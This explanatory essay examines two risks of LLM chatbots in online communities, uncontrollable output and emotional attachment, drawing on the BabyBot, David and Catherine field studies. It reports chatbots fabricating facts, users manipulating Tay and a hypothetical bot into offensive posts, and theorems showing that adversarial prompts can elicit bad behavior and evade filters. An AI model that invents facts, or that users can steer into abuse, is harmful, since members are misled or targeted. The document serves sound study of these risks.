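# Uncontrollable content and unwanted attachment: two risks of putting language-model chatbots in online communities

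## Chatbots as participants in online communities

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary written language. For most of their history, chatbots have talked to one person at a time, but many now also post in shared spaces such as Discord servers, Facebook groups, livestream chats and public social media threads. A community chatbot is one that talks in a shared space where every member can see its messages. Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that writes a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece from a probability distribution. Community chatbots that use an LLM carry two risks that earlier community bots hardly posed. They can post things that nobody who runs them wrote or approved, and members can form an emotional attachment to them that is harmful to the members.

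### Who has power in an online community

*The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) defines online communities as virtual spaces where people engage around shared interests or goals and where social rules govern how they interact. In practice, this means a group that meets repeatedly in the same place and has its own members, norms and moderators. A Discord server for fans of one video game is a clear example. X as a whole is not a community in this sense, though a long public thread there has some of the same features, such as regulars, onlookers and a shared sense of what behavior is unacceptable.

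Platforms such as Discord, Reddit and Twitch own the space, write the rules that bind everyone in it, and supply the moderation tools. *PolicyKit* (2020) reports that most communities use a system of roles and permissions that gives administrators and moderators broad privileges over ordinary members, usually because it is the platform's default and is hard to change. Moderators, many of them volunteers, enforce the community's rules. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), Reddit lets them moderate as they see fit if they follow four basic rules set by Reddit. Ordinary members have the least say, and some critics call the arrangement "digital feudalism".

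Adding a bot to a community also adds an operator, the person or organization that deploys and configures it. The operator may be the platform, a company, a researcher or the community's own staff, but rarely ordinary members. According to the guide *Discourse AI*, connecting the forum software Discourse's bot to a Discord server requires administrator access to the forum and the "Manage Server" permission on Discord, both of which ordinary members lack. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) points out that communities often adopt bots from outside developers, who seldom know the group well and typically leave once the bot works. Where a few members can build bots themselves, their skill gives them an informal rank above everyone else.

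The platform can in turn constrain the operator. Discord (2024) requires developers to give users a way to report problems with an application, and to review and act on those reports. It also forbids automated messages sent to keep a server active. That rule matters for social bots because people often build them to revive quiet groups. A bot that starts conversations to fill a silence may break the rule, though one that answers when a member addresses it probably does not.

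### Tool bots and social bots

Bots worked in online communities long before LLMs. On Twitch, a livestreaming site where viewers talk in a chatroom beside the video, a viewer can type "!wallpaper" and a bot called Nightbot will post a set line about the streamer's wallpaper. *The Social Roles of Bots* (Seering, Flores and colleagues, 2018) describes Twitch bots that welcome new followers, filter out banned words and unauthorised links, answer typed commands, and run raffles and small games. The streamer chooses the bot and configures it. The average bot sent well over ten times as many messages as the average human. Reddit's Automoderator, which removes posts that break a forum's rules, and Wikipedia's ClueBot NG, which reverts damaging edits, are tool bots of the same kind.

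People talk to a social bot for the sake of conversation, but the line between social bots and other bots is blurry. People can like a bot that doesn't use an LLM or even converse much. They attributed intelligence and personality to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, and Twitch viewers grew fond of TranscriberBot, an accessibility tool, partly because it failed to transcribe gaming slang correctly.

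Bots that held a conversation with a group hardly existed before LLMs. Seering, Luria and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Dyadic Interactions*, searched a large index of computing literature for work on text chatbots and sorted the 104 papers that remained after screening. They then did the same for 130 chatbots in use outside universities.

| Type of chatbot | How it communicates | Research papers | Bots in use |
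|---|---|---|---|
| Dyadic | Mainly one-to-one with a user | 91 | 103 |
| Broadcasting | Posts that many people see, outside any group conversation | 6 | 14 |
| Multiparty | Back-and-forth conversation involving several users | 6 | 13 |

One paper fitted no single type. The second set of numbers is weaker because the team was collecting kinds of chatbot rather than measuring how common each kind was, and it warned readers not to rely on the proportions. Even so, both counts support the same conclusion. The few group bots in the research literature were also all designed as tools to support a community rather than as members of it.

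Seering and colleagues wanted to change that and outlined seven roles a bot might play, including a storyteller, a clown, a dependent newcomer and an antagonist who provokes the group into discussing its values. They saw turn-taking as a serious technical obstacle. In a group conversation, nobody tells participants when to speak, and people rely on cues such as status and tone that a program does not get.

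By 2026 LLM bots had entered group conversation in several forms, mostly avoiding the turn-taking problem by answering when a member tags them. People on X call the chatbot Grok into public threads this way, and *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) counted more than 7.1 million posts doing so in the last seven days of August 2025. The largest deployment of bots with invented personalities in these sources is a group-chat system described in *GCAgent* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which ran for over 350 days and let users create their own bots by filling in a form. Users made more than a million bots, 97% of them for companionship, casual conversation and other entertainment. Minors made up 65% of weekly active users. In a controlled comparison, adding the bots raised message volume by 28.8%.

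Other deployments are closer to the old tools. *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base* (2025) presents a Discord bot that answers technical questions about PETSc, a library of scientific software. On six Discord servers, Kuo and colleagues spent five days testing a system that lets members write and revise their bot's instructions together, which is still unusual. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, opened an assistant for group planning to the public on October 19, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*.

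### One bot, many people

A chatbot in a private chat responds to one person, but in a group several people steer it at once, and language models are poorly prepared for this. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to training. The examples that teach a model to converse normally contain a single user, and the feedback used to refine it is normally reduced to a single score. When several people write to the bot, the software therefore labels their messages with names and combines them into the input meant for one user. The model has to work out from the text alone who wants what. Its training gives it no rule for settling conflicts, so it may favor whoever writes most assertively or most often.

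Yang and colleagues tested 26 models and found that they followed instructions markedly worse when users' wishes conflicted, and that they leaked more private information as conversations went on. The tests imitated an office, with a chief executive who outranked an engineer and a personnel director entitled to see salaries. Discord servers have ranks too, but these seldom determine which member's joke the bot should play along with, so a community bot often faces the same conflicts with no policy to apply. If its short-term memory covers the whole channel, one member's messages also affect the replies the next member receives.

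The replies are also public. A false or abusive message can reach people who didn't ask the chatbot anything, and bystanders can correct it, mock it or report it to a moderator, none of which happens in a private chat. How much this matters depends on how many people see the reply. Dozens may be watching on a busy server, but half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues followed up had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours.

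Chatbots in communities also raise a question of consent. Somebody who installs a companion app has chosen to talk to a bot, but a community member may encounter one because a moderator added it. The only sure way to avoid it may be to leave, which means losing touch with the other members. Members have even less choice when the platform itself operates the bot. The Next Web (2026) reported that in five countries where Meta was testing its assistant in the public feed of Threads, users could mute its replies or mark its posts as uninteresting but could not block the account.

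Many bots are both public and private, so a whole bot should not be classed as one or the other. Developers of the PETSc bot can vet its answers to emailed questions before they are sent, but users can also message the bot directly, and *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base* acknowledges that these users may receive false answers nobody has checked. Similarly, a member may first meet a character in front of the whole server but do most of their talking to it where no moderator is watching.

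### How a bot produces one reply

A Discord bot from 2023 makes a convenient example because its design is simple and its makers documented it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fictional Worlds, Real Connections*, put two characters from an unreleased video game, David and Catherine, into the game's Discord server, where members could chat with them. GPT-3, an LLM from the company OpenAI, wrote most of the replies. One exchange with Catherine went through these steps:

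1. A member posts a message in the character's channel.
2. An input filter, a program that screens messages before the model receives them, scans the text for words on a list of offensive terms.
3. A second program compares the message with a list of expected questions. If it finds a close match, the bot posts an answer that the team wrote in advance, and the LLM plays no part.
4. Otherwise the software assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives before it replies. It contains a description of the character, an account of where she is in the story, and the last five rounds of conversation.
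5. The LLM generates a reply.
6. An output filter scans the reply against the list of offensive terms, and the bot posts it for everyone to see.

Later systems keep this basic design but make it more elaborate. Meng and colleagues' group-chat system replaces the plain word list at the end with automated quality checks, corrects some errors, and makes the model try again when a reply fails.

An LLM bot differs from earlier bots in the fifth step. X says on its help page that Grok relies on models that predict the most likely word or symbol to follow a given text. More exactly, the model assigns a probability to every piece of text in its vocabulary, where a piece is a short word or part of one. The software picks a piece, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. Because of sampling, the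 same question with the same prompt can get two different answers, and one unlikely piece early on can lead to a reply the operator did not expect.

Nightbot has no such step. A streamer who sets up twenty commands can read all twenty replies before the stream starts, except for any viewer's name the bot fills in, and delete any that are offensive or wrong. Nobody can do this for an LLM. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, roughly the size of GPT-3's, there are 50,000 to the power of 20, or about 10^94, possible sequences of just twenty pieces. Nearly all are gibberish that the model would almost never produce, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could read. The operator of an LLM bot can change which replies are likely by writing a better prompt or a stricter filter. Catherine's stored answers at step 3 use the older method, but only for questions her designers had expected.

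### The origin of the pairing

Sun and colleagues also raised the two concerns together. Reviewing earlier work, they credited researchers with a Twitch chatbot that acted as a social member of its community, but objected that this work had not considered the potential impact of current LLMs, "such as uncontrollable content generation and human attachment". The remark is one sentence long, and its citation is slightly off. The description fits BabyBot, a Twitch chatbot from 2020, but the reference is to the 2019 review, which did not involve building a bot.

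This criticism is a little unfair, since the people it is aimed at did not have LLMs of this kind. They had also considered bad output. In their 2019 review, Seering and colleagues discussed Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for what it learned from Twitter users, and suggested that a bounded community with a strong identity might teach a bot to behave better than the open internet had. They expected bots to blunder as human newcomers do, and thought the blunders could become part of a bot's history with the group. That attitude is reasonable toward a clumsy bot with a limited repertoire, but harder to maintain when the bot is fluent and can say nearly anything.

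Unwanted attachment is the less settled of the two risks. Sun and colleagues define neither term, and they do not say that attachment is bad. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend giving characters emotions and distinct personalities because these can make people more engaged, and they see it as a strength of Catherine's that some members felt she behaved like a friend.

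## Two field experiments, on Twitch and on Discord

Sun and colleagues criticized BabyBot, a Twitch chatbot, for not considering LLMs. BabyBot generated its sentences with a much older method, while their own characters, David and Catherine, ran on GPT-3. In both experiments, researchers put a bot with a personality into an existing gaming community and let members interact with it more or less as they liked. The communities differed in size, platform and purpose, so comparing the experiments cannot isolate the effect of the LLM, but it does give a fair idea of what changes when a bot can talk about anything.

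### A bot that grew up in one channel

In the summer of 2019, a team at Carnegie Mellon University placed BabyBot in the channel of a Twitch streamer who had about 1,500 followers and usually 10 to 30 people watching at once. The bot ran for more than thirty hours across ten streams over three weeks, as Seering, Luria and colleagues report in *It Takes a Village* (2020). It passed through four ages, from Baby to Teenager, each lasting two or three streams.

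As a Baby, the bot ran on rules. Roughly every twenty minutes it entered a state such as hunger, and members could type "!feed" and name a food. The program preferred foods with more syllables, but nobody figured this out. If a member addressed the bot by name, it answered with a gurgle or a face made of typed characters.

From the Toddler phase onward, a Markov chain wrote much of what BabyBot posted. A Markov chain here is a record of which words have followed which in a source text. To write a sentence, the program repeatedly takes the last word or few words it has written and picks at random among the words that followed them in the source. BabyBot's only source was the channel's own chat, about a thousand messages when the bot began to form phrases. The team wanted the bot to learn only from this community, which ruled out a model trained in advance on other text, and a neural network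 trained from scratch would have needed far more than a thousand messages.

This made BabyBot quite different from Nightbot, which the same streamer also used. As with an LLM, nobody could read BabyBot's sentences before it posted them. But apart from some scripted lines and baby noises, it could use only words that members had typed. The team could also read its entire source text and delete any message they disliked. GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of word pieces, and nobody who deploys it can review them that way.

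### Safeguards against another Tay

The team designed BabyBot partly in response to Tay. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users led it to post racist and sexist messages. The company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Seering and colleagues had already suggested that a close community might be a better teacher. They blame the project's premise more than its technology, and argue that few parents would let Twitter raise their child.

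That explains only part of what went wrong. Many of Tay's worst posts were phrases that users had told it to repeat, and a rule against repeating strangers would have stopped those on any platform. But others, including one that denied the Holocaust, were not repetitions.

BabyBot's main safeguard was the choice of channel. The lead researcher got the streamer's consent early and spent a long time watching the community to learn its norms. Most regulars knew one another, at least online, and had an interest in keeping the channel pleasant. The software also left messages with banned words out of the source text. A researcher watched whenever the bot was running and could shut it down at any moment. The chat moved slowly enough for the team to remove other messages by hand, or to restore harmless ones that the software had excluded. Members could opt out, after which the bot ignored their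 messages.

The researcher never had to shut the bot down. In three weeks, no member posted anything particularly sexist, racist or homophobic. The worst behavior was insults, joke threats, commands such as "!punch" and a campaign to make the bot like vodka. The insults and threats faded as people got used to the bot.

The record is good, but the test was easy because hardly anyone seriously tried to spoil the bot. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the community, the word list or the researcher would have coped if someone had. Seering and colleagues suggest a trial in a community with more conflict. They also acknowledge that how well their methods work depends on scale, since a determined troublemaker can get around a short word list and nobody can watch hundreds of copies of a bot at once.

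### How members treated BabyBot

Forty-six people posted 5,716 messages in the channel during the study. Only eighteen of them addressed the bot, in 550 messages. The bot posted 1,154 messages, far more than most people in the channel did, and slightly more than half of the bot's messages were unprompted.

Members soon began to talk as if they were raising the bot. One kept feeding it vodka and claimed to be proud when it later posted "some vodka thinking". Others acted as strict parents. *Designing Chatbots as Community-Owned Agents* (Luria, Seering and colleagues, 2020) reproduces an exchange in which the bot posted something about hitting and three members told it off. The bot could not learn from a rebuke, because it added chat messages to its source text without evaluating them. Telling it not to hit gave it, if anything, more material about hitting.

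About halfway through, members decided that "BabyBot" no longer suited a bot that was growing up. They discussed alternatives, held a quick poll and chose "PeteBot", and the researchers created a new Twitch account with that name. Shortly afterward, a regular bought the bot a subscription to the channel. Nearly all the regulars had a subscription, which cost $5 and gave access to the channel's own emotes (small custom pictures used in chat). Members also began to greet the bot when they arrived, as they greeted each other.

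One of the bot's most frequent conversation partners was a woman other members teasingly called the community's "mother", a role she had long resisted. When she asked the bot to tell her more, it replied that she "is nobodys mom of any kind". She was delighted, apart from the missing apostrophe, and the streamer congratulated her on being set free. The people in the chat understood the joke, but the Markov chain did not. It had probably picked up the words from earlier arguments about the nickname.

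The team originally wanted the bot to sound as human as possible. But members were less interested when it sounded like just another user than when it posted something almost coherent and they could work out together what it might mean. They ignored sentences that made no sense at all.

These bonds were affectionate but also playful and largely shared. When the bot went offline for a few seconds of repairs, members joked that it had died. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone was distressed. However, the researchers worked from chat logs and video and did not interview or survey members, so they could have missed private feelings. Seering and colleagues also admit that three weeks may be too short to tell whether members had accepted the bot or were enjoying its novelty. The streamer, at least, asked to keep running it after the study.

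Members developed a sense of ownership over the bot, but Luria and colleagues caution that this feeling may be false when a commercial provider controls the bot and collects the data. BabyBot's members could rename their bot because the researchers were willing to change the account for them.

### David and Catherine

The Discord community had formed around an unreleased futuristic shooting game, which Sun and colleagues give the alias "DE". Its server had 97,841 members, but only 100 to 200 were usually active. The server already had a GPT-3 chatbot called Jerry, a "traveller in the metaverse" who chatted but had no continuing story.

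David arrived in November 2022. In the story he works for a company called BioTech, discovers that it is involved in illegal mind-control research, and runs away with the evidence. Some of what he posted was scripted and some was generated. The team wrote the story in advance, including every branch of the plot, and the bot posted one illustrated episode a day. After a few introductory days, each episode ended with a choice, such as whether David should go on trusting a friend who had shot him. Members voted by clicking an emoji, and the next day's episode followed the option with more votes.

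Members could talk to David at any time in a separate channel, where GPT-3 wrote his replies. This chatbot used the same word filter and three-part prompt format (character, story so far, last five rounds of conversation) as Catherine in the earlier example, and the story part grew longer as the episodes went on.

Catherine, a hacker from David's story, had her own event in February 2023, with the same arrangement plus a set of fixed replies.

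| | BabyBot | David | Catherine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the trial | Ten streams in three weeks | Six days | Four days |
| Source of the replies | Rules and a Markov chain | GPT-3 | GPT-3 and fixed replies |
| People who talked to the bot | 18 | 1,049 | 907 |
| Messages to the bot or in its channel | 550 | 31,278 | 20,767 |

Far more people talked to David than were usually active on the server, probably because his event coincided with a public test of the game. Most did not stay long, and 287 of them sent more than ten messages. Slightly fewer people talked to Catherine, but 317 of them sent more than ten messages. An average of 206 people took part in the daily votes in David's event and 222 in Catherine's.

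Sun and colleagues attribute Catherine's lower message total to a quieter server, but her event was also two days shorter. Both channels averaged about 5,200 messages a day. Catherine's channel accounted for 89% of all activity on the server, against 30% for David's, and they conclude that she was a catalyst for engagement. But the percentages imply that traffic in the other channels fell from roughly 12,000 messages a day during David's event to about 640 during Catherine's, so her share was higher mainly because the other channels were quieter. It's still impressive that she drew about as many messages a day as David without a game test to bring people in. However, there are no figures for the days just before either event, so it is impossible to say how much of the conversation was new and how much moved over from other channels.

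The volume of messages also rules out BabyBot's style of supervision. David's channel received nearly as many messages in one day as the Twitch channel did in three weeks. Sun and colleagues don't mention anyone watching the channel, ready to turn the bot off, and deleting a member's message would not have changed what GPT-3 had already learned. They relied on the prompt and the word filter, which can catch a slur but not an invented fact.

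### The invention of Gustav Weiz

During David's event, players asked him who ran BioTech. The team had not given the company a boss, so the prompt didn't include a name, and GPT-3 made one up, Gustav Weiz. This was a fabrication, a false statement that the model presents as fact, although in this case there was no correct answer yet.

Players then asked David about "Gus", and the model made up further details. It made up other names at other times, but Gus appeared most often because players kept using his name. The prompt held only five rounds of conversation, so the name would soon have dropped out if players hadn't repeated it. Each mention put the name back into the prompt and made the model likely to use it again.

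The team liked the character, so they added him to David's prompt as the boss of BioTech and rewrote the ending of the story. In the original, a different faction inside the company had been controlling the villain, Dan. In the new version, Gus appears in person, has his men restrain Dan, and warns David to keep quiet about what he has seen. The team left out invented details that added little to the plot. Sun and colleagues remark that the name resembles that of Gustavo Fring, a crime boss in the television series *Breaking Bad*. The name may have come from there, since an LLM can draw on anything in its training text. BabyBot could have said "Gustav" only after a member had typed it.

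The episode ended well because the operators owned the fictional world and could make the statement true afterward. Rewriting the script won't help if a bot invents a server rule or an accusation against a member. Even in this favorable case, the team had to either adopt Gus or contradict what many players had already heard. They considered his appearance a lucky improvisation, but concluded that they needed better control over what the model made up.

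### Catherine's fixed replies

Their remedy was to write some of Catherine's answers in advance, on topics such as her age, the city and its gangs. Some of these answers came with a picture. Answering these questions without GPT-3 also saved time and money.

Some regulars noticed the result and disliked it. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Talk with Hybrid Agents* (2024), gives their complaints more fully than the original paper. One member said that Catherine, supposedly a skilled hacker, had claimed not to know a programming language. Another found that some of Catherine's answers contradicted each other. A third was tired of evasions such as "It's a blind spot for me". Two of the three preferred David, who had no fixed replies. One recalled that he never repeated himself, and the other found him "more open".

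The member who had tired of the evasions asked the team to let the model generate more of the answers, even if it sometimes went off topic. As a moderator, he might have to deal with the consequences. Sun and colleagues largely agreed with him, advising designers to consider avoiding fixed replies and to find other ways to manage generated text.

I would not put much weight on that advice.

The evidence for this is what three people remembered, and David's event had taken place three months earlier with a different story. The fixed replies also may not have caused every fault. GPT-3 probably generated the answer that a hacker knows no programming language, since nobody is likely to have written that in advance. The contradictions are easier to attribute to the new design, because nothing kept the stored answers consistent with the generated ones. One interviewee, though, liked the replies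 with clues and pictures.

The benefit of the fixed replies is just as uncertain, because Sun and colleagues introduced them to reduce fabrication but did not count fabrications for either character. The complaints suggest that stored answers may make a character more predictable but less enjoyable to talk to, though nobody measured either effect.

### What the core members were asked

Apart from the activity figures, the evidence on Catherine comes from questionnaires completed by 15 people and interviews with eight of them, seven men and one woman. All 15 were among the server's most active members and were in regular contact with the game's staff. The team surveyed none of the nearly 900 other people who talked to Catherine, and did not collect the views of people who tried her once and disliked her or who found her channel a nuisance.

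The members chatted with Jerry and rated him before Catherine's event, then rated Catherine after it. She scored higher for seeming to have emotions, a personality and goals, and much higher for making people want to keep interacting. Jerry scored slightly higher for consistency, usefulness, satisfaction and overall enjoyment. Sun and colleagues conclude that storytelling "significantly enhances" engagement and believability, but they report no statistical test, and with 15 people the small differences could easily be due to chance.

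Even the large differences may not be due to storytelling. Members had known Jerry for months, while Catherine was new, came with illustrations and votes, and was the center of an event to promote the game. Everyone also rated the two bots in the same order. A fairer comparison would have given some members Catherine with her story and others the same character without it.

The questionnaires did not measure attachment. The closest item was about whether members wanted to keep interacting with the bot, which they could want simply because they enjoyed it. No item covered whether they relied on Catherine for comfort, spent less time with other people because of her, or missed her when she was gone.

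The interviews contain some hints. One member invented a past as an orphan whom the villainous company had modified, told it to Catherine, and received sympathy. The moderator felt he ought to help her because she was new and would be around for only a few days. Several members found her more real because she could refuse requests, such as one for a date. They often formed this impression by watching her talk to someone else. One man found talking to her "more meaningful and productive than general chats with other players", whereas BabyBot's members mostly enjoyed their bot together.

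Sun had reason to look into this further. In an earlier survey of 268 users of Wander, her storytelling bot on the messaging app WeChat, 34.3% identified it as a friend and 13.1% said it gave them a sense of company when they felt lonely. Her thesis also describes a chatbot she built in 2018, modeled on Li Bai, a Chinese poet known for his love of alcohol. When the bot got drunk, it went offline to sleep. Some of her friends, especially those who seemed eager for love, were very sad when this happened and kept messaging the bot to ask when it would be back.

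## What it means for a chatbot's output to be uncontrollable

Sun and colleagues warned of "uncontrollable content generation" without saying what controlling a bot would involve. Control has three parts. Specification means deciding beforehand what the bot will post, as a streamer does by writing Nightbot's replies. Interception means stopping a message after the bot writes it but before members see it. Reversal means undoing a message's effects, for example by deleting it or posting a correction.

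Uncontrollable generation is the production of text or images that the operator can make less likely but can neither specify in advance nor rule out. The definition concerns whether the operator can specify or intercept output, not whether they can undo it afterwards. Undoing a bad message can reduce its harm, but the limits on doing so are mostly not specific to LLMs, since nobody can make people forget what they have read. However, deleting a post from a channel does not necessarily delete it from the record that the software uses to build the next prompt, so a message that members can no longer see may still shape an LLM bot's replies.

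Specification fails completely for an LLM bot that converses freely, because it has far more possible replies than anyone could read. Interception can still succeed if a person reads each reply before it is sent, as the PETSc developers can with emailed answers, but this is hardly practical in a busy channel. David's channel received about 5,200 messages a day. If half of them were his, a person checking them around the clock would have had about 33 seconds for each. Most operators therefore rely on filters, which stop only what they can detect.

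Older designs gave operators more control but were worse at conversation. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, noted that earlier mental health chatbots, most of which followed written rules or chose from stored answers, often gave unnatural or irrelevant replies.

### Why operators cannot specify an LLM's replies

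Sampling is the most obvious reason a chatbot's output is uncontrollable, but removing it would not solve the problem. An operator can often set the software to pick the most probable piece of text every time, so that the same prompt normally produces the same reply. The operator still has to run the prompt to see the reply, and cannot run every prompt that might come up.

Instructions influence the model but don't guarantee that it will comply. A word filter blocks any message that contains a listed word. An instruction such as "never discuss politics" is text in the prompt that makes political replies less probable but can't block them. The effect can still be substantial. The AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on the company's chat site than without them.

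The operator also writes only part of the prompt. The rest is recent conversation, so to specify David's replies, Sun and colleagues would have had to specify what more than a thousand players typed.

In long conversations, the bot's replies also drift, or change gradually, as earlier messages accumulate in the prompt. A rude reply that gets a laugh becomes an example for the model to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, includes tests with long simulated conversations because some problems may emerge only in them. A short memory limits drift but makes the bot forget what members have told it.

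### Fabrication, misuse and permitted content

People often use "uncontrollable" for several problems that call for different responses. Suppose a gardening server has an LLM bot called Moss.

- **Uncontrollable generation:** A member asks for a joke about slugs, and Moss posts one that mocks disabled people, although its instructions forbid this.
- **Fabrication:** A newcomer asks about the rules, and Moss replies that the server bans photos on Sundays. No such rule exists.
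- **Deliberate misuse:** A member who dislikes another member spends an evening getting Moss to insult her.
- **Permitted content:** The operator has set Moss to swear, and some members find it unpleasant.

The first three can overlap. The false rule is also uncontrollable generation if the operator could not have prevented it, and the member with a grudge is exploiting the same weakness that produced the slug joke. Moderators can ban that member, but the ban would do nothing about the joke. The swearing is different because the operator chose it and can turn it off, so calling it uncontrollable would excuse the operator's decision.

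*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. Users complained most often about chatbots failing to be "valid and reliable", a risk category that includes fabrication. An LLM sorted the complaints, and its categories matched those of human coders 87% of the time in a check of 200 entries. The figures reflect what people chose to write about, which may differ from what most often goes wrong.

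### The chance of at least one failure

A chatbot that rarely gives unacceptable replies can still give one if it posts enough. If each reply has probability p of being unacceptable, independently of the others, then the probability that all n replies are acceptable is (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one is unacceptable is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table shows the chance that an LLM bot would fail at least once at the scale of the two field experiments, posting either as many replies as BabyBot did (1,154) or one for every interaction recorded in David's channel (31,278).

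| Failure rate per reply | 1,154 replies | 31,278 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 68% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

These rates are assumptions, since nobody measured either bot's failure rate. The right-hand column also treats every recorded interaction as a reply, although many were members' own messages. If half were replies, the 96% would fall to 79%. A failure rate that seems excellent for one conversation is still too high for a busy channel. Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% over 31,278 replies would require a rate of about 1 in 3 million.

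Real replies are not independent, partly because some topics are riskier than others. Suppose 1% of a model's replies concern one sensitive topic, and the model fails on 1% of those replies and never on any others. Its average failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A chess server may never have a failure, while a support group devoted to the topic would have one in about every hundred replies. The average across all users can therefore overstate or understate the risk to a particular community.

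Failures can also cause further failures, as when players' questions kept bringing Gustav Weiz back into David's prompt. The formula still gives the chance of a first failure, because until then there is nothing to repeat, but it does not give the number of bad replies that follow. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a bot would produce about three new failures in 31,278 replies. If each bad reply led on average to 0.9 more, there would be about thirty in total. If each led to one or more, a false statement could circulate until somebody stepped in. In a group, anyone who reads the error can bring it up again, whereas a private chat has only one person who can.

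### What theory has proved about training

Several theorems limit what operators and developers can guarantee. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) studied whether training can protect a model against a user who wants it to misbehave. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Training makes the ill-behaved part's weight, α, small. They proved that if α is above zero, some input makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. This input needs at most (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β sentences, where ε is the remaining gap between the behavior of the whole model and that of its ill-behaved part, and β measures how different the two parts are.

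Developers gain little by making the ill-behaved part of the model rarer, because the input required to elicit bad behavior grows only logarithmically. Making that part a thousand times rarer lengthens the required input by 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for models of the Llama family, which puts the increase below two sentences. Standing instructions from the operator also give limited protection, because the required input grows in proportion to their length. A conversation is somewhat safer than a single message, because the model's own well-behaved replies enter the prompt and make further good behavior more likely.

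The proof assumes that the model divides into two sufficiently distinct parts, that the bad part stays bad whatever the input, and that nothing adjusts the model while it is running. It also assumes a determined user who can write a long enough message. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so for the experiments the team trained a separate model to stand in for the bad part. The theorem does not predict how often ordinary members would cause the same behavior by accident, which is what most communities need to know.

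*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses the different question of how much any training method can improve a given base model on a given measure of good behavior. It derives an upper limit that holds for every training algorithm. The derivation assumes an ideal measure and a fixed base model, so developers can still do better by starting from a better model.

### What theory has proved about filters

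*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that filters outside the model cannot always work. Its main theorem shows that, for some possible models, a prompt filter cannot tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that the filter cannot see the model's internal workings, that innocent prompts are varied, and that time-lock puzzles exist. Such puzzles are quick to set, but solving them takes a minimum amount of computing time, which the model has and the filter lacks.

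A second theorem covers filters that screen replies. For any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's replies are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

These theorems are existence results, and Ball and colleagues constructed their models for the proofs. They acknowledge that the behavior may look contrived, but argue that weaknesses which seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency. Their argument is a good reason not to trust a filter completely, but the theorems do not show that the filter on an ordinary Discord server will fail.

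Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize, so their result does not concern an obvious slur. A plausible lie about a member is harder to catch, but for a simpler reason than the one in the proof. The filter usually has no way to check whether the claim is true.

### What theory has proved about fabrication

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that developers cannot eliminate fabrication from an LLM used as a general problem solver. They treat both the model and the truth as computable functions, which are functions a computer program could calculate, and count any mismatch as a fabrication. No LLM can learn every computable function, so every LLM will give wrong answers to some inputs.

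*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the same result, that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but also shows that the probability of meeting one of those inputs can be made as close to zero as desired. Both can be true because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, but no Discord member is likely to ask one. Making the probability this low requires enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be. The proof shows that low failure rates are possible in principle, but not that any existing model has reached them.

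A statistical argument says more about actual models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived a minimum rate of fabrication for some kinds of fact, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result. They considered a base model, which has learned to imitate its training text but has had no further training. Any such model can also serve as a judge of whether a statement is valid, by checking whether it gives the statement a high enough probability. They proved that

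error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold used for judging. Calibration means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. Ordinary training also tends to make δ small. A base model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore often produce false ones.

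How often a base model gets facts wrong depends on how many of them are rare in its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text and facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, which contains mistakes, to cause more errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the earlier bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless a further assumption is made about how probable those statements are.

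Members often ask community bots about local matters, such as who founded the server or why a moderator left. Such facts appear rarely or never in the training text, so unless the operator puts them in the prompt, these are the questions that a model that guesses is most likely to get wrong.

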